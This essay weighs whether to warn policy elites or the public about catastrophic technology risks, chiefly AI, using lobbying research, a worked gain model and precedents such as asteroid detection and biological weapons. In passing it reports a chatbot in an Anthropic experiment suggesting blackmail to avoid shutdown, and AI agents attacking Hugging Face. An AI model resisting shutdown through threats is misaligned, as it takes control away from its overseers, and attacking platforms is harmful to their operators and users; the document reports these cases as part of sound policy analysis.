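# Whether to inform the public or policy elites about catastrophic technology risks

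## What can be told, to whom, and how it might reduce a risk

People who believe that a technology could cause a catastrophe disagree about whom to warn. Some would start with a few hundred legislators, officials and experts, and fear that a public campaign begun too early can do harm. Others think governments act on such dangers only when voters press them. Some also argue that people have a right to hear about a threat to their lives, whatever the effect on policy. This disagreement has come up over nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, the ozone layer, the climate and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

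Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb faced this choice in 1945, when they appealed privately to officials before turning to the public. Researchers who study threats to human survival later took up the question, and on AI their backers at first focused mainly on elites. For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously. The money helped people who shared the concern move into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. By April 2026, some groups in the movement were also paying YouTube creators to warn a mass audience.

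### The risks and the audiences

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as under a world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but almost certainly not an existential one.

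Usage varies. A 2022 act of Congress, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limits "existential risk" to outcomes that end in human extinction, which excludes the dictatorship. Philosophers also disagree about the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of expected value or of potential. A more basic problem for someone drafting a warning is that listeners may picture a different danger from the one the speaker has in mind. Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries about global catastrophic biological risks and found that even they shared no definition. Most thought first of influenza and the Black Death, but those who followed advances in biotechnology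 worried more about engineered pathogens.

Policy elites are legislators, ministers, officials and their advisers, together with the experts and company leaders they listen to. The general public is everyone who has no special role in decisions about the technology, and warnings reach them mostly through mass and social media.

Scientists can belong to either the policy elite or the public. A virologist who advises a health ministry is part of the policy elite, while one whom officials have never consulted counts here as a well-informed member of the public. Scientists also do much of the warning. Schoch-Spana and colleagues describe them as key champions in earlier cases because of their expertise, social influence and international networks. Schoch-Spana's team also asks whether people worried about extreme pandemics could become an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared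 knowledge of a problem who use their standing to influence policy.

Company leaders belong with the policy elites, and they make some of the decisions about AI themselves. Someone who wants an AI company to hold back a model can achieve this without a new law by persuading the head of the company. Journalists mostly pass information on to others. A newspaper story reaches voters and ministers at the same time, so a warning in the press rarely has only one audience.

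### What a warning can contain

A warning about a risk, such as engineered pathogens, can contain four kinds of information. The first is a claim that the risk exists, for example that somebody could make a virus worse than any natural one. The second is the likelihood, such as the chance of such an attack in the next ten years. The third is a view about what should be done, for example that companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA. The fourth is technical detail that could help someone cause the harm, such as a recipe for the virus.

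Arguments about public campaigns rarely concern instructions for causing harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and one of his clearest examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A campaigner can withhold the sequence and still tell the public everything else. However, Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea adds to the danger even though the idea is already in print. On that view, merely saying that a risk exists may sometimes help an attacker.

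A campaigner can tell people that a risk exists, how likely it is, and what to do about it. The claim that a risk exists is simple enough to fit into the title of a video. Likelihood is harder to convey, because specialists disagree about it and a layperson can do little except choose whom to trust. On AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, while some campaigners think the time to act may be running out. Schoch-Spana and colleagues advise pairing the problem with a solution, because a warning without one can leave people hopeless. Proposing a remedy also creates opponents, since any rule burdens somebody. The request depends on the audience too. A campaigner can ask a legislator to amend a particular bill, but can usually ask a viewer only to write to a legislator.

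### Three objections to telling the public

People who would rather not campaign in public may hold any of three views, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- **The public matters less as an audience.** An hour spent on officials does more good than an hour spent on voters. Anyone can believe this and still be glad that somebody else makes the videos, particularly somebody who is good at videos and would be bad at briefing ministers.
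- **The public should be told later.** Campaigners should wait until the evidence is firmer, say, or until there is a definite proposal for voters to support. This is a claim about timing, and a person who holds it may expect the public to matter more than officials in the end.
- **Telling the public does net harm.** If so, even a campaign that cost nothing would be a mistake.

Evidence for one of these views often does little to support the others. If a briefing visibly influences a committee, that is a reason to brief more committees, but it doesn't show that a video for the public would do harm. A campaign that leaves voters indifferent wastes its budget, but it does harm only if it makes something worse, for instance by turning one party against the whole subject. Arguments about effectiveness also don't answer someone who believes in a right to know, because that person can agree that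 officials matter more and still object to keeping the public uninformed.

### Inside strategy, outside strategy and salience

An inside strategy tries to change policy by persuading decision-makers directly, often in private, through advisory boards, consultations and personal contacts. An outside strategy informs and mobilises the public to put pressure on decision-makers, using press releases, petitions and demonstrations. The distinction comes from research on interest groups, which Tresch reviews in *Outside Lobbying* (2021). Publishing a warning need not belong to either strategy, since someone may publish because they think people have a right to know, without planning to pressure anyone.

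Scholars long treated public pressure as a fallback for groups that could not get meetings with policymakers. Later studies found that most groups use both public pressure and private lobbying, although some researchers warn that public pressure can damage a group's private dealings with policymakers. De Bruycker and Beyers, in *Lobbying strategies and success*, compared the two in European Union lawmaking and found neither inherently more successful. They studied ordinary legislation, so the result applies only loosely to extinction risks, but it does count against any general rule that one works better than the other.

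Tresch also notes that groups with a diffuse cause tend to appeal to the public because they lack regular access to policymakers. The groups worried about AI have a very diffuse cause too, but rich donors and sympathetic people in government gave them access, so they could choose between appealing to the public and lobbying policymakers directly.

An outside strategy depends on salience, which is how much weight people give an issue compared with others. People can hold a view on an issue without giving it much weight. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64 per cent of US adults held that view, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. When AP-NORC asked two weeks later which issues were among the most important to people's votes in the midterm elections, 85 per cent named the economy and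 35 per cent named AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Even 35 per cent overstates the salience of catastrophic AI risk, because respondents could name several issues and "AI" covers much besides catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists now working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

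An issue's salience also changes for reasons unrelated to the issue. Good Authority, a political science site, gives the example of an economic crisis that temporarily distracts voters from immigration without changing anyone's views on it.

### From telling someone to lowering a risk

A warning lowers a risk only by way of several steps. It has to reach people, some of them have to believe it, and some of the believers have to give it priority over other concerns. Some of those must then act, and their acts must change a decision. Against the result stand the side effects, such as a hostile party or an attacker with a new idea. If each step is a number, the sum is

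gain = *N* × *b* × *p* × *a* × *d* − *h*

where *N* is the number of people reached, *b* the share who come to believe because of the warning, *p* the share of those believers who make it a priority, and *a* the share of those who act. The effect of one act on the chance of the right decision is *d*, and *h* is the harm from side effects, in the same unit as the gain.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid for elsewhere drew 1.6 million. Suppose the money for that one video could instead have bought briefings for 150 legislators, and that both efforts aim at the same safety law. Every number in the table is invented, but the million viewers are based on the 1.6 million views, reduced to allow for people who watched twice or left after ten seconds.

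| Step | Briefings | Video |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 150 | 1,000,000 |
| Come to believe | 40%, or 60 people | 5%, or 50,000 people |
| Make it a priority | 25% of believers, or 15 | 4% of believers, or 2,000 |
| Act | 40% of those, or 6 | 25% of those, or 500 |
| Effect of one act on the law's chances | 0.5 percentage points | 0.002 percentage points |
| Gain before side effects | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
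| Side effects | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Net gain | 2.8 points | 0.5 points |

The briefings come out ahead here because of the assumption that one legislator's act is worth 250 letters from citizens. With 6 acts from the briefings and 500 letters from the public effort, the two would be equal before side effects if an act were worth about 83 letters. A view count doesn't help estimate this ratio, which may also depend on where the letters come from. Spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, 500 letters come to barely more than one per district, but the same 500 from the district of one undecided committee chair might count for much more.

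If each letter is worth ten times as much as the table assumes, the video adds 10 points, minus half a point for side effects, and does far better than the briefings. At a tenth of the assumed value, it adds only 0.1 points, so the side effects make it harmful on balance. The video's makers could not easily tell which case is true.

Belief is nearly as hard to measure, and the error may make the briefings look more effective than they are, because the legislators who accept a meeting about extinction may be the ones who already worry about it. If 40 of the 60 believers held that view beforehand, the briefings persuaded only 20, two of whom go on to act. The gain before side effects then drops from 3.0 points to 1.0, the same as the video's.

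People who come to see a risk as a priority may not vote accordingly. Leeper and Robison found in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* that the importance people attach to an issue plays an insignificant part in how they vote. If that holds for catastrophic risks, a campaign could raise the issue's priority among the public and still give legislators little electoral reason to act. It would have to rely on letters, donations and volunteers.

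Timing also affects the video's gain. An accident might triple the share of believers who make the risk a priority, from 4 to 12 per cent, which would raise the gain before side effects to 3.0 points. The argument for telling the public later depends on this increase, so it holds only if the accident is survivable and comes before the decision.

The table also treats the two efforts as independent. Suppose letters from voters embolden the legislators who have had a briefing, so that 60 per cent of those who care about the risk act instead of 40. Nine of them now act, which adds 1.5 points, more than the video achieved by itself. Or suppose the video turns the law into a partisan dispute and the share falls to 20 per cent. Three legislators act, and the two efforts together yield 1.8 points, a full point less than the briefings alone, even though the video persuades just as many viewers.

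## The case for informing policymakers and experts first

In the worked example, the briefings did better than the video because one legislator's act counted as much as 250 letters from citizens. People who favor informing policy elites first have reasons to expect a ratio like that. They argue that only a few people make the decisions that matter, and that campaigners can reach those people sooner than they can persuade an electorate. Most voters will not give much weight to a strange and remote danger until it has hurt somebody. Governments have also addressed some dangers that hardly any voters asked them to address.

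Many people who argue this way today are worried about AI. An early version of their thinking appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all domains. Bostrom recommended building a capable base of supporters, including donors who understood existential risk, and thought it could be worth giving up some technical progress to recruit the right people. Bostrom told The Register (2015) that the more clever and altruistic people joined early, the more they would shape the field's culture. This advice concerns recruiting rather than lobbying, and it favours a narrow audience mainly while a field's habits are still forming.

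### A small number of decision-makers

A law on AI safety depends heavily on a few dozen committee members and their staff. Officials in one or two departments then write the detailed rules, and the heads of a handful of companies decide what to build. If these people understand the risk and act on it, policy can change even if most of the country never hears about the risk.

A small audience can also follow a more complicated message. A campaigner can spend an hour discussing a proposal's weak points with an official, whereas a message for millions has to be short, and the media may distort it. Leicht (2025), in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that this matters especially for AI, because nobody yet knows much about which policies will work. Leicht thinks that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand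 by 2025. A few well-informed advocates can revise a request quickly, but members of a mass movement often see a change of goal as a betrayal.

Policy elites, however, have interests of their own. In *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) collected opinions on how the world's elites would handle advanced AI, including a bleak one from the economist James Miller. Miller imagines a gambler who thinks a horse is too unlikely to win to be worth a bet, then reads in the small print that the world will end if the horse loses. The gambler now has nothing to lose by betting, because money would be useless if the horse lost. Miller expects investors in superhuman AI to reason the same way, and rival governments to rush to develop it because they fear each other.

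Other people in Muehlhauser's collection were more hopeful. Jonah Sinick, a former charity researcher, pointed out that a catastrophe would also harm powerful people who don't care about the distant future. Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk, noted that a German atomic bomb would have benefited somebody, unlike an AI that kills everyone.

Miller's racetrack analogy also doesn't fit the people an inside strategy tries to reach. A gambler has no influence on the race, and a small shareholder has little influence on AI development. But the head of a large AI company helps decide whether the technology gets built at all, so an accurate warning gives that person a reason to stop. The race between governments is a harder objection to answer, because a government that believes the warning may still fear that its rival won't slow down, so both would have to be persuaded.

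Muehlhauser asked whether elites would handle the creation of AI well and answered "probably not". A person can agree with him and still want to brief elites first, because there would be little reason to warn them if they were certain to manage the risk unaided.

### How experts influence governments

Political scientists have studied how a small group of experts can change what a state does. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on epistemic communities, Haas (1992) defined such a community as a group of experts who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. They need not be natural scientists or come from the same discipline.

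In Haas's account, experts first gain influence when policymakers are uncertain. A minister who hears of a threat to the ozone layer may not know what the country's interests are, because they depend on chemistry the minister doesn't understand. Experts explain how the process works and the likely results of each response, which helps the government decide what it wants. Officials then delegate work to the experts, and some gain power inside ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes part of the routine. A government that has accepted this view may persuade others to do the same, and cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

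Informing experts inside government is one answer to the objection that politicians leave office. A minister who takes a warning seriously may lose the next election to someone who has never heard of the subject, but experts inside the ministry often stay on. There are also many of them. Haas reports that in 1983 scientists, engineers and computer specialists made up 15 per cent of the US government's white-collar workforce, compared with 6 per cent of the workforce outside government. A new administration can still close their office or ignore their memos.

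In Haas's account, governments don't always follow experts' advice. Leaders often fail to notice how little they understand, and may not ask for help until there is a crisis. The contributors to the journal issue drew on one view that leaders then defer to whoever can give credible technical advice, and another that they take only the advice that serves aims they already have. One contributor, G. John Ikenberry, concluded from the economic settlement after the Second World War that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Haas adds that when experts are divided, politics tends to settle the issue.

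Specialists disagree about the danger of extinction from AI, which is a problem for people who warn policymakers about it. But an expert community may not need complete agreement to influence policy. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits American experts with a key role in the international spread of nuclear arms control, and describes them as several factions that shared some views and opposed common rivals.

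Haas's contributors tried to isolate the effect of experts by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had developed little since Haas's work, and that most studies had looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Case studies can show how experts gained influence, but they give a poor idea of how often experts warn a government without effect.

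Experts also sometimes influence policy through the public. Haas describes scientific reports that reach the news and put pressure on voters and policymakers at the same time. When a government acts after such a report, observers can easily credit the experts alone and overlook the public pressure.

### Time

An adviser can brief a minister within a week, but changing the minds of an electorate may take years, and most voters can do little about the issue until an election. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, a plan that starts with a decade of public education is too slow.

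The value of this advantage depends on how much warning people have before human-level AI arrives. In Muehlhauser's collection, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects people to see it coming, perhaps years in advance, and governments to grow more concerned as it approaches. The cryptographer Wei Dai pictures elites scrambling to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late. Reaching officials now is more urgent in Dai's scenario than in Christiano's, which may leave time to reach the public as well.

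Reaching an official quickly also doesn't guarantee a quick decision, especially one that needs many countries. Bostrom saw a reason to start international cooperation early, while nobody knew which project would win and every project could gain from a promise to share the benefits. Yet he thought a formal worldwide agreement would be hard to reach before many more people recognised the prospect of superintelligence. As a first step, he proposed a norm that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Responsible individuals and organisations would adopt it voluntarily, a wider group would endorse it later, and governments could eventually put it into law and treaties.

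### Voters and remote risks

Most people worry about what affects their daily lives, which is consistent with the polls described earlier. Supporters of the elite-first view expect voters to give extinction more weight only after AI has done serious and visible harm. Asteroids and pandemics vary in size, so a small one can serve as a warning, but an AI may escape human control without a smaller disaster happening first. A strategy that depends on public alarm could therefore fail if the danger arrives suddenly.

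Policy elites neglect remote risks as well. At a 1981 workshop on asteroid and comet impacts, some experts put the chance that an impact would destroy civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a person's lifetime. The figure was extremely uncertain, but Chapman and Morrison pointed out in *Risk to Civilization* that modern societies sometimes refuse to accept smaller risks, and complained that this one had gone "almost undiscussed and undebated". Officials were slow to take it up even after the press had. In 1998, Chapman wrote in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that the US disaster agency still showed no serious interest and that a senior NASA official had deliberately played the subject down.

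An inside strategy requires persuading far fewer people. Winning over one voter in a hundred probably doesn't change any election, but one interested member of the right committee can put a clause into a bill. For example, *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids* recounts a House hearing at which the California congressman George Brown argued for cataloguing dangerous asteroids even though the chance of an impact was small. Officials' neglect is therefore easier to overcome than voters' neglect, though one legislator can't always secure funding.

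### Asteroids

People who argue that governments handle some risks without popular demand often cite asteroids. No mass movement has called for telescopes to detect them, but officials have their own reasons to act, such as avoiding blame later or protecting the economy.

The early pressure did come from specialists. Chapman, an astronomer who took part, recounts that in June 1980 a panel advising NASA proposed studying the danger. NASA then brought astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts together for the 1981 workshop. For most of that decade, the risk remained a subject for specialists.

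On 23 March 1989 an asteroid larger than an aircraft carrier passed through a point in Earth's orbit that the planet had left six hours earlier. Astronomers noticed it only after it had passed. In June the NASA scientist David Morrison gave a presentation to a House subcommittee. The following April the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics called for a systematic search in *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990), noting that suitable telescopes cost only 2 to 3 million dollars each. A House committee then directed NASA to hold two workshops, one of them on finding asteroids faster, and called it "only prudent" to assess the threat. The workshops' proposals soon reached the general public through coverage such as Time's *Look Out*.

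Funding came more slowly. NASA proposed six new telescopes at a cost of about 50 million dollars, plus 10 to 15 million a year to run them, but the survey never took that form, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. They credit much of the later momentum to the comet that struck Jupiter in July 1994. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. That March a mistaken forecast of a possible impact in 2028 had made headlines around the world, and two asteroid films drew large audiences that summer. Chapman thought the films were beginning to force officials to take the danger more seriously. NASA still lacked the money for a purpose-built network, so it adapted little-used telescopes and reached the target at the end of 2010.

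A second mandate, in 2005, required NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Physics Today's *NASA pushes for asteroid detection satellite* cites Lindley Johnson, a NASA official, as saying that Congress never provided adequate funds and NASA never asked for more. In the early 2020s, Landis and colleagues reported that astronomers had still not found more than 60 per cent of these objects. NASA did set up a planetary defence office in 2016, three years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people.

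Specialists supplied the idea, the estimates and the plans, and a few legislators turned them into instructions. To that extent, the asteroid precedent supports informing experts and policymakers first. But several of the government's larger steps followed events that the public had also seen, and it is hard to separate the effect of those events from the specialists' influence. An asteroid search is also easy to ask for because it burdens no industry and gives astronomers and aerospace engineers more work. Chapman even worried about their self-interest distorting the response. A law that holds back a profitable AI model would face much stronger opposition.

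### Biological weapons and AI chips

Another favourite precedent is the end of the American biological weapons programme. Muehlhauser quotes Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who called it a "shining example". In Joy's account, the United States gave up these weapons because it realised that they would take enormous effort to create, but that terrorists or rogue states could then easily copy them.

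Experts did argue against biological weapons in private. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made the case to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and British diplomats had proposed a separate treaty on the weapons in 1968. But the White House took up the question during a public row. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve-gas trial. A television documentary in early 1969 led a congressman, Richard McCarthy, to challenge the army in public, while opponents of the Vietnam War attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides there. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review that spring, partly because of mounting criticism from Congress. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

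Much of the public anger concerned chemical weapons, which the United States kept. Public pressure helped bring about the review, but it doesn't explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons in particular. The private arguments probably mattered more to that decision, and they were easier to accept because military planners saw limited use for biological weapons and the country already had a nuclear deterrent. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

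US export controls on AI chips are a better precedent in one respect, because they cost a powerful industry sales. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced chips to China. There was no popular campaign for the rule. But its main stated purpose was to slow China's military modernisation, which both parties already supported. The rule therefore fits the view that leaders take advice when it serves aims they already have, and it is weak evidence that they would accept similar costs to prevent a catastrophe that no enemy is planning.

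All these cases also come from people looking for successes. Risks that experts raised and governments ignored without publicity are much less likely to be cited as precedents.

### A priority among audiences

If the argument succeeds, the next hour or dollar should go to informing policymakers and experts, but that priority can change. The twentieth briefing for the same committee will probably add less than the first, and at some point legislators may believe the warning but see no political reward for acting on it. Voters can supply that reward. Even Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, credits public support for AI regulation with helping to persuade 99 senators to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws. In a later comment, Leicht explained that the objection was to organising such support strategically; on this view, public engagement that arises by itself is welcome.

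The argument for informing policymakers and experts first doesn't justify withholding information from the public, because it doesn't show that telling people does harm. In a 1990 paper calling for an asteroid search, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) wanted experts to draw up the plans, but also wrote that "the entire subject should be openly and thoroughly debated".

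## How warning the public too early could do harm

Some people think a public campaign can make a catastrophe more likely. Its predictions may prove wrong and discredit everyone who made them. It may give ideas to attackers or rival governments, and people may remember a garbled version of its message. Frightened people may despair instead of acting, and a few may turn violent.

### Predictions that fail

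In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and political leaders promised to look into it. Some people who shared the concern worried that these warnings had succeeded too soon. They thought AI that dangerous was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, while press coverage made it sound imminent.

In one imagined version of 2028, AI has brought many of the promised benefits and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 now seems silly, much as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the exhaustion of the planet's resources, came to seem to critics who mocked it. Politicians who staked their reputations on the issue are embarrassed and don't want to hear about it again. But the danger is only now becoming acute, so campaigners have lost the public's trust just before they need it.

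The people who made this argument still wanted the warnings to continue. They wanted campaigners to say clearly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, that it could well take more than a decade, and that the work is slow enough that it needs to start now. They also advised cooperating with researchers who study AI's present harms, since events might make those researchers look right in the meantime.

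Others replied that AI would keep improving visibly, so even in 2033 few people would think the warnings of 2023 were foolish. But progress might also reassure people, because someone who has used a helpful chatbot for ten years may find it hard to believe that a later model could kill them.

AP-NORC's September poll showed that public concern had not faded by late 2026. AI had also become visibly more dangerous. That spring, the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit weaknesses in all major operating systems and browsers (Wright, 2026, *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*). In July, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models,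 for about two and a half days.

An incident like this doesn't necessarily vindicate the people who warned of extinction. California's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blame OpenAI for testing dangerous models carelessly. Someone can accept that account, and want much stricter rules for OpenAI, without becoming more worried about extinction.

Critics have also accused campaigners of crying wolf, though mainly over jobs. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained of "extreme" predictions that "haven't come to fruition". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, found some support for this in a survey of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a year earlier that AI could eliminate half of entry-level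 white-collar jobs, but US unemployment in March was only 4.3 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in people discounting such warnings, and a year is too short to test Amodei's. Still, listeners who come to doubt predictions about unemployment may also doubt predictions about extinction, especially when the same people make both.

Predictions with a date are the easiest to discredit. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, portrays AI overtaking humans within a few years. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raised the worry that such scenarios exhaust people and, if they prove wrong, make later warnings less believable. One of the scenario's creators replied that the short timeline was sincere, but had since lengthened it by about a year and gave even odds by the end of 2028. Readers who remember only the year in the title may not care that the forecast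 was honest.

The post also proposed that if the signs of danger have grown by 2028 but no disaster has happened, worried people should consider working on their own fear before working on any AI strategy. This test would count against many accurate warnings, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent expects no catastrophe nine times out of ten.

Research on false alarms gives some support to the crying-wolf argument. Designers of safety systems set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity so that they miss few real dangers. Operators who hear many false alarms trust the system less and respond more slowly, according to studies cited in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Results from driving simulators are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites some experiments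 in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond and others in which the rate of false alarms made little difference.

Volcanoes are a closer comparison, because officials must decide whether to alarm a whole population. In 1976 the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people around La Soufrière, on Guadeloupe, but the feared eruption did not happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) notes that later assessments found the evacuation justified, while failures to warn before other eruptions brought lasting criticism. Its review of earlier research also suggests that forecasters can keep people's trust by being open about uncertainty, and that they lose it fastest when people hear every alert as a yes-or-no prediction. This supports the advice from 2023 to admit that the date is unknown. The comparison is limited, though, because people who live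 beside a volcano already know about the danger.

### Ideas for attackers and rivals

Bostrom classifies information hazards by how the information spreads and by the harm it does. A blueprint is dangerous because of its detail, but Bostrom points out that a bare idea can be enough for a capable developer. Merely showing that a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to try to build one. Drawing attention to a threat is dangerous because attackers must search through many possible ways to do harm to find a good one. Experts who constantly discuss defending against viruses suggest to them that viruses are worth pursuing. Al-Qaeda's leaders, for instance, seem to have become interested in biological weapons partly because of Western warnings about them.

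The typology also separates enemies, who use information to do harm, from competitors, who may harm others merely by getting ahead. Competitors are an especially awkward problem for people who warn about superintelligence, because warning that it could kill everyone also implies that it would be extremely powerful. This could encourage the race between governments that Miller expects.

Governments, investors and engineers can use that information, but most of the public cannot, so this hazard counts against briefing policy elites at least as much as against a public campaign. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, two of the most influential donors to AI safety work, were also early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, but the company now builds some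 of the most capable models in the world.

A warning can do this kind of harm only if it reaches someone who can act on the idea and hadn't already thought of it. That was more likely when few people took advanced AI seriously. By 2026 every major government already knew that AI was powerful. A small group looking for a weapon might still learn something from a warning about a specific weakness, so there is a better case for keeping that weakness quiet than for hiding the general danger.

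Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the idea is valuable. In the 1980s, the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, and helped make it a bestseller. Bostrom listed these hazards without estimating how common or serious they are, so his list helps someone check a planned warning for dangers but can't show that the warning would do more harm than good.

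### Messages that lose their detail

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explains why the Centre for Effective Altruism was wary of the mass media. The centre promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Vaughan defines fidelity as how accurately an idea is passed on, and judges a way of communicating by four things: how many ideas it can convey, in how much depth, whether the audience can give useful feedback, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, whereas a long private conversation does well.

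Vaughan's main example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Its supporters had discussed the idea at length, including in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis. They considered, for example, whether someone else would do the same good if a person turned a job down. After press interviews, one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

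Vaughan uses a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt to argue that the damage might last. Publicity can make people aware of an idea without making them like it. Such publicity may win some supporters quickly but reduce the number who could ever be won over. The argument assumes that many people would have liked the idea if they had first heard a fuller version. Vaughan supports it with examples but does not measure the effect.

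Online audiences can make the problem worse by rewarding the most alarming version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. He took the new word from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but viewers could easily misunderstand what had happened.

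Lurid publicity could also damage efforts to inform policy elites. Bostrom notes that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Officials might avoid meetings about extinction for the same reason.

One reply is that more coverage can correct a poor first impression. *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that much of the discussion is shallow and recommends giving people more exposure to the arguments. The writer was sceptical at first but was persuaded after hearing respectable people explain their concern. This is only one person's experience, and people who formed a bad impression and stopped listening are unlikely to write such posts.

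Some misunderstandings also matter more than others. A voter who thinks superintelligence will arrive next year, when it is really ten years away, may still support a sensible law, while one who pictures an army of metal robots may support a useless one. Campaigners can also choose a message that loses little meaning when shortened, such as "Experts disagree about whether this technology could kill everyone, and companies are building it anyway." If campaigners say nothing, people may get their first impression from a film or a company that wants no regulation.

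### Fear without a remedy

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against frightening messages. According to the summary of their work in *Appeal to fear in health care*, people may stop paying attention, turn against the person giving the warning, or forget the message and play down the threat.

The extended parallel process model, a widely used theory of how people respond to warnings, predicts that people who see a serious threat and a workable response will try to control the danger. If they see the threat but no workable response, they will react defensively and try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) explains that people need to believe both that the response works and that they can carry it out.

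Researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening people changes what they do, and health organisations disagree as well. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours the technique, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Reviews of the evidence give some support to each side:

- *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and the frightening version made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.
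- Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 participants. Threatening messages did frighten people, with a large correlation of 0.64, but earlier research had disagreed about whether they changed anyone's driving.
- A meta-analysis of 93 studies on preventing disease, cited in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, found that messages about the benefits of acting persuaded people better than messages about the losses from not acting.
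- Another meta-analysis, cited in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, found that health messages based on the extended parallel process model had positive effects on behaviour.

A warning about extinction from superintelligence is more likely than most health warnings to leave people feeling helpless, because they can't protect themselves from it the way they can get vaccinated against tetanus. They can write to a legislator, but the legislator may ignore the letter, and one legislator's vote may not decide anything.

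ControlAI seems to have this problem in mind with a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title promises something anyone can do, but a sceptical viewer may doubt it would work. A campaign for a particular bill with an upcoming vote can make a more believable promise. This is a reason to wait for a definite proposal, although experts could also write one sooner.

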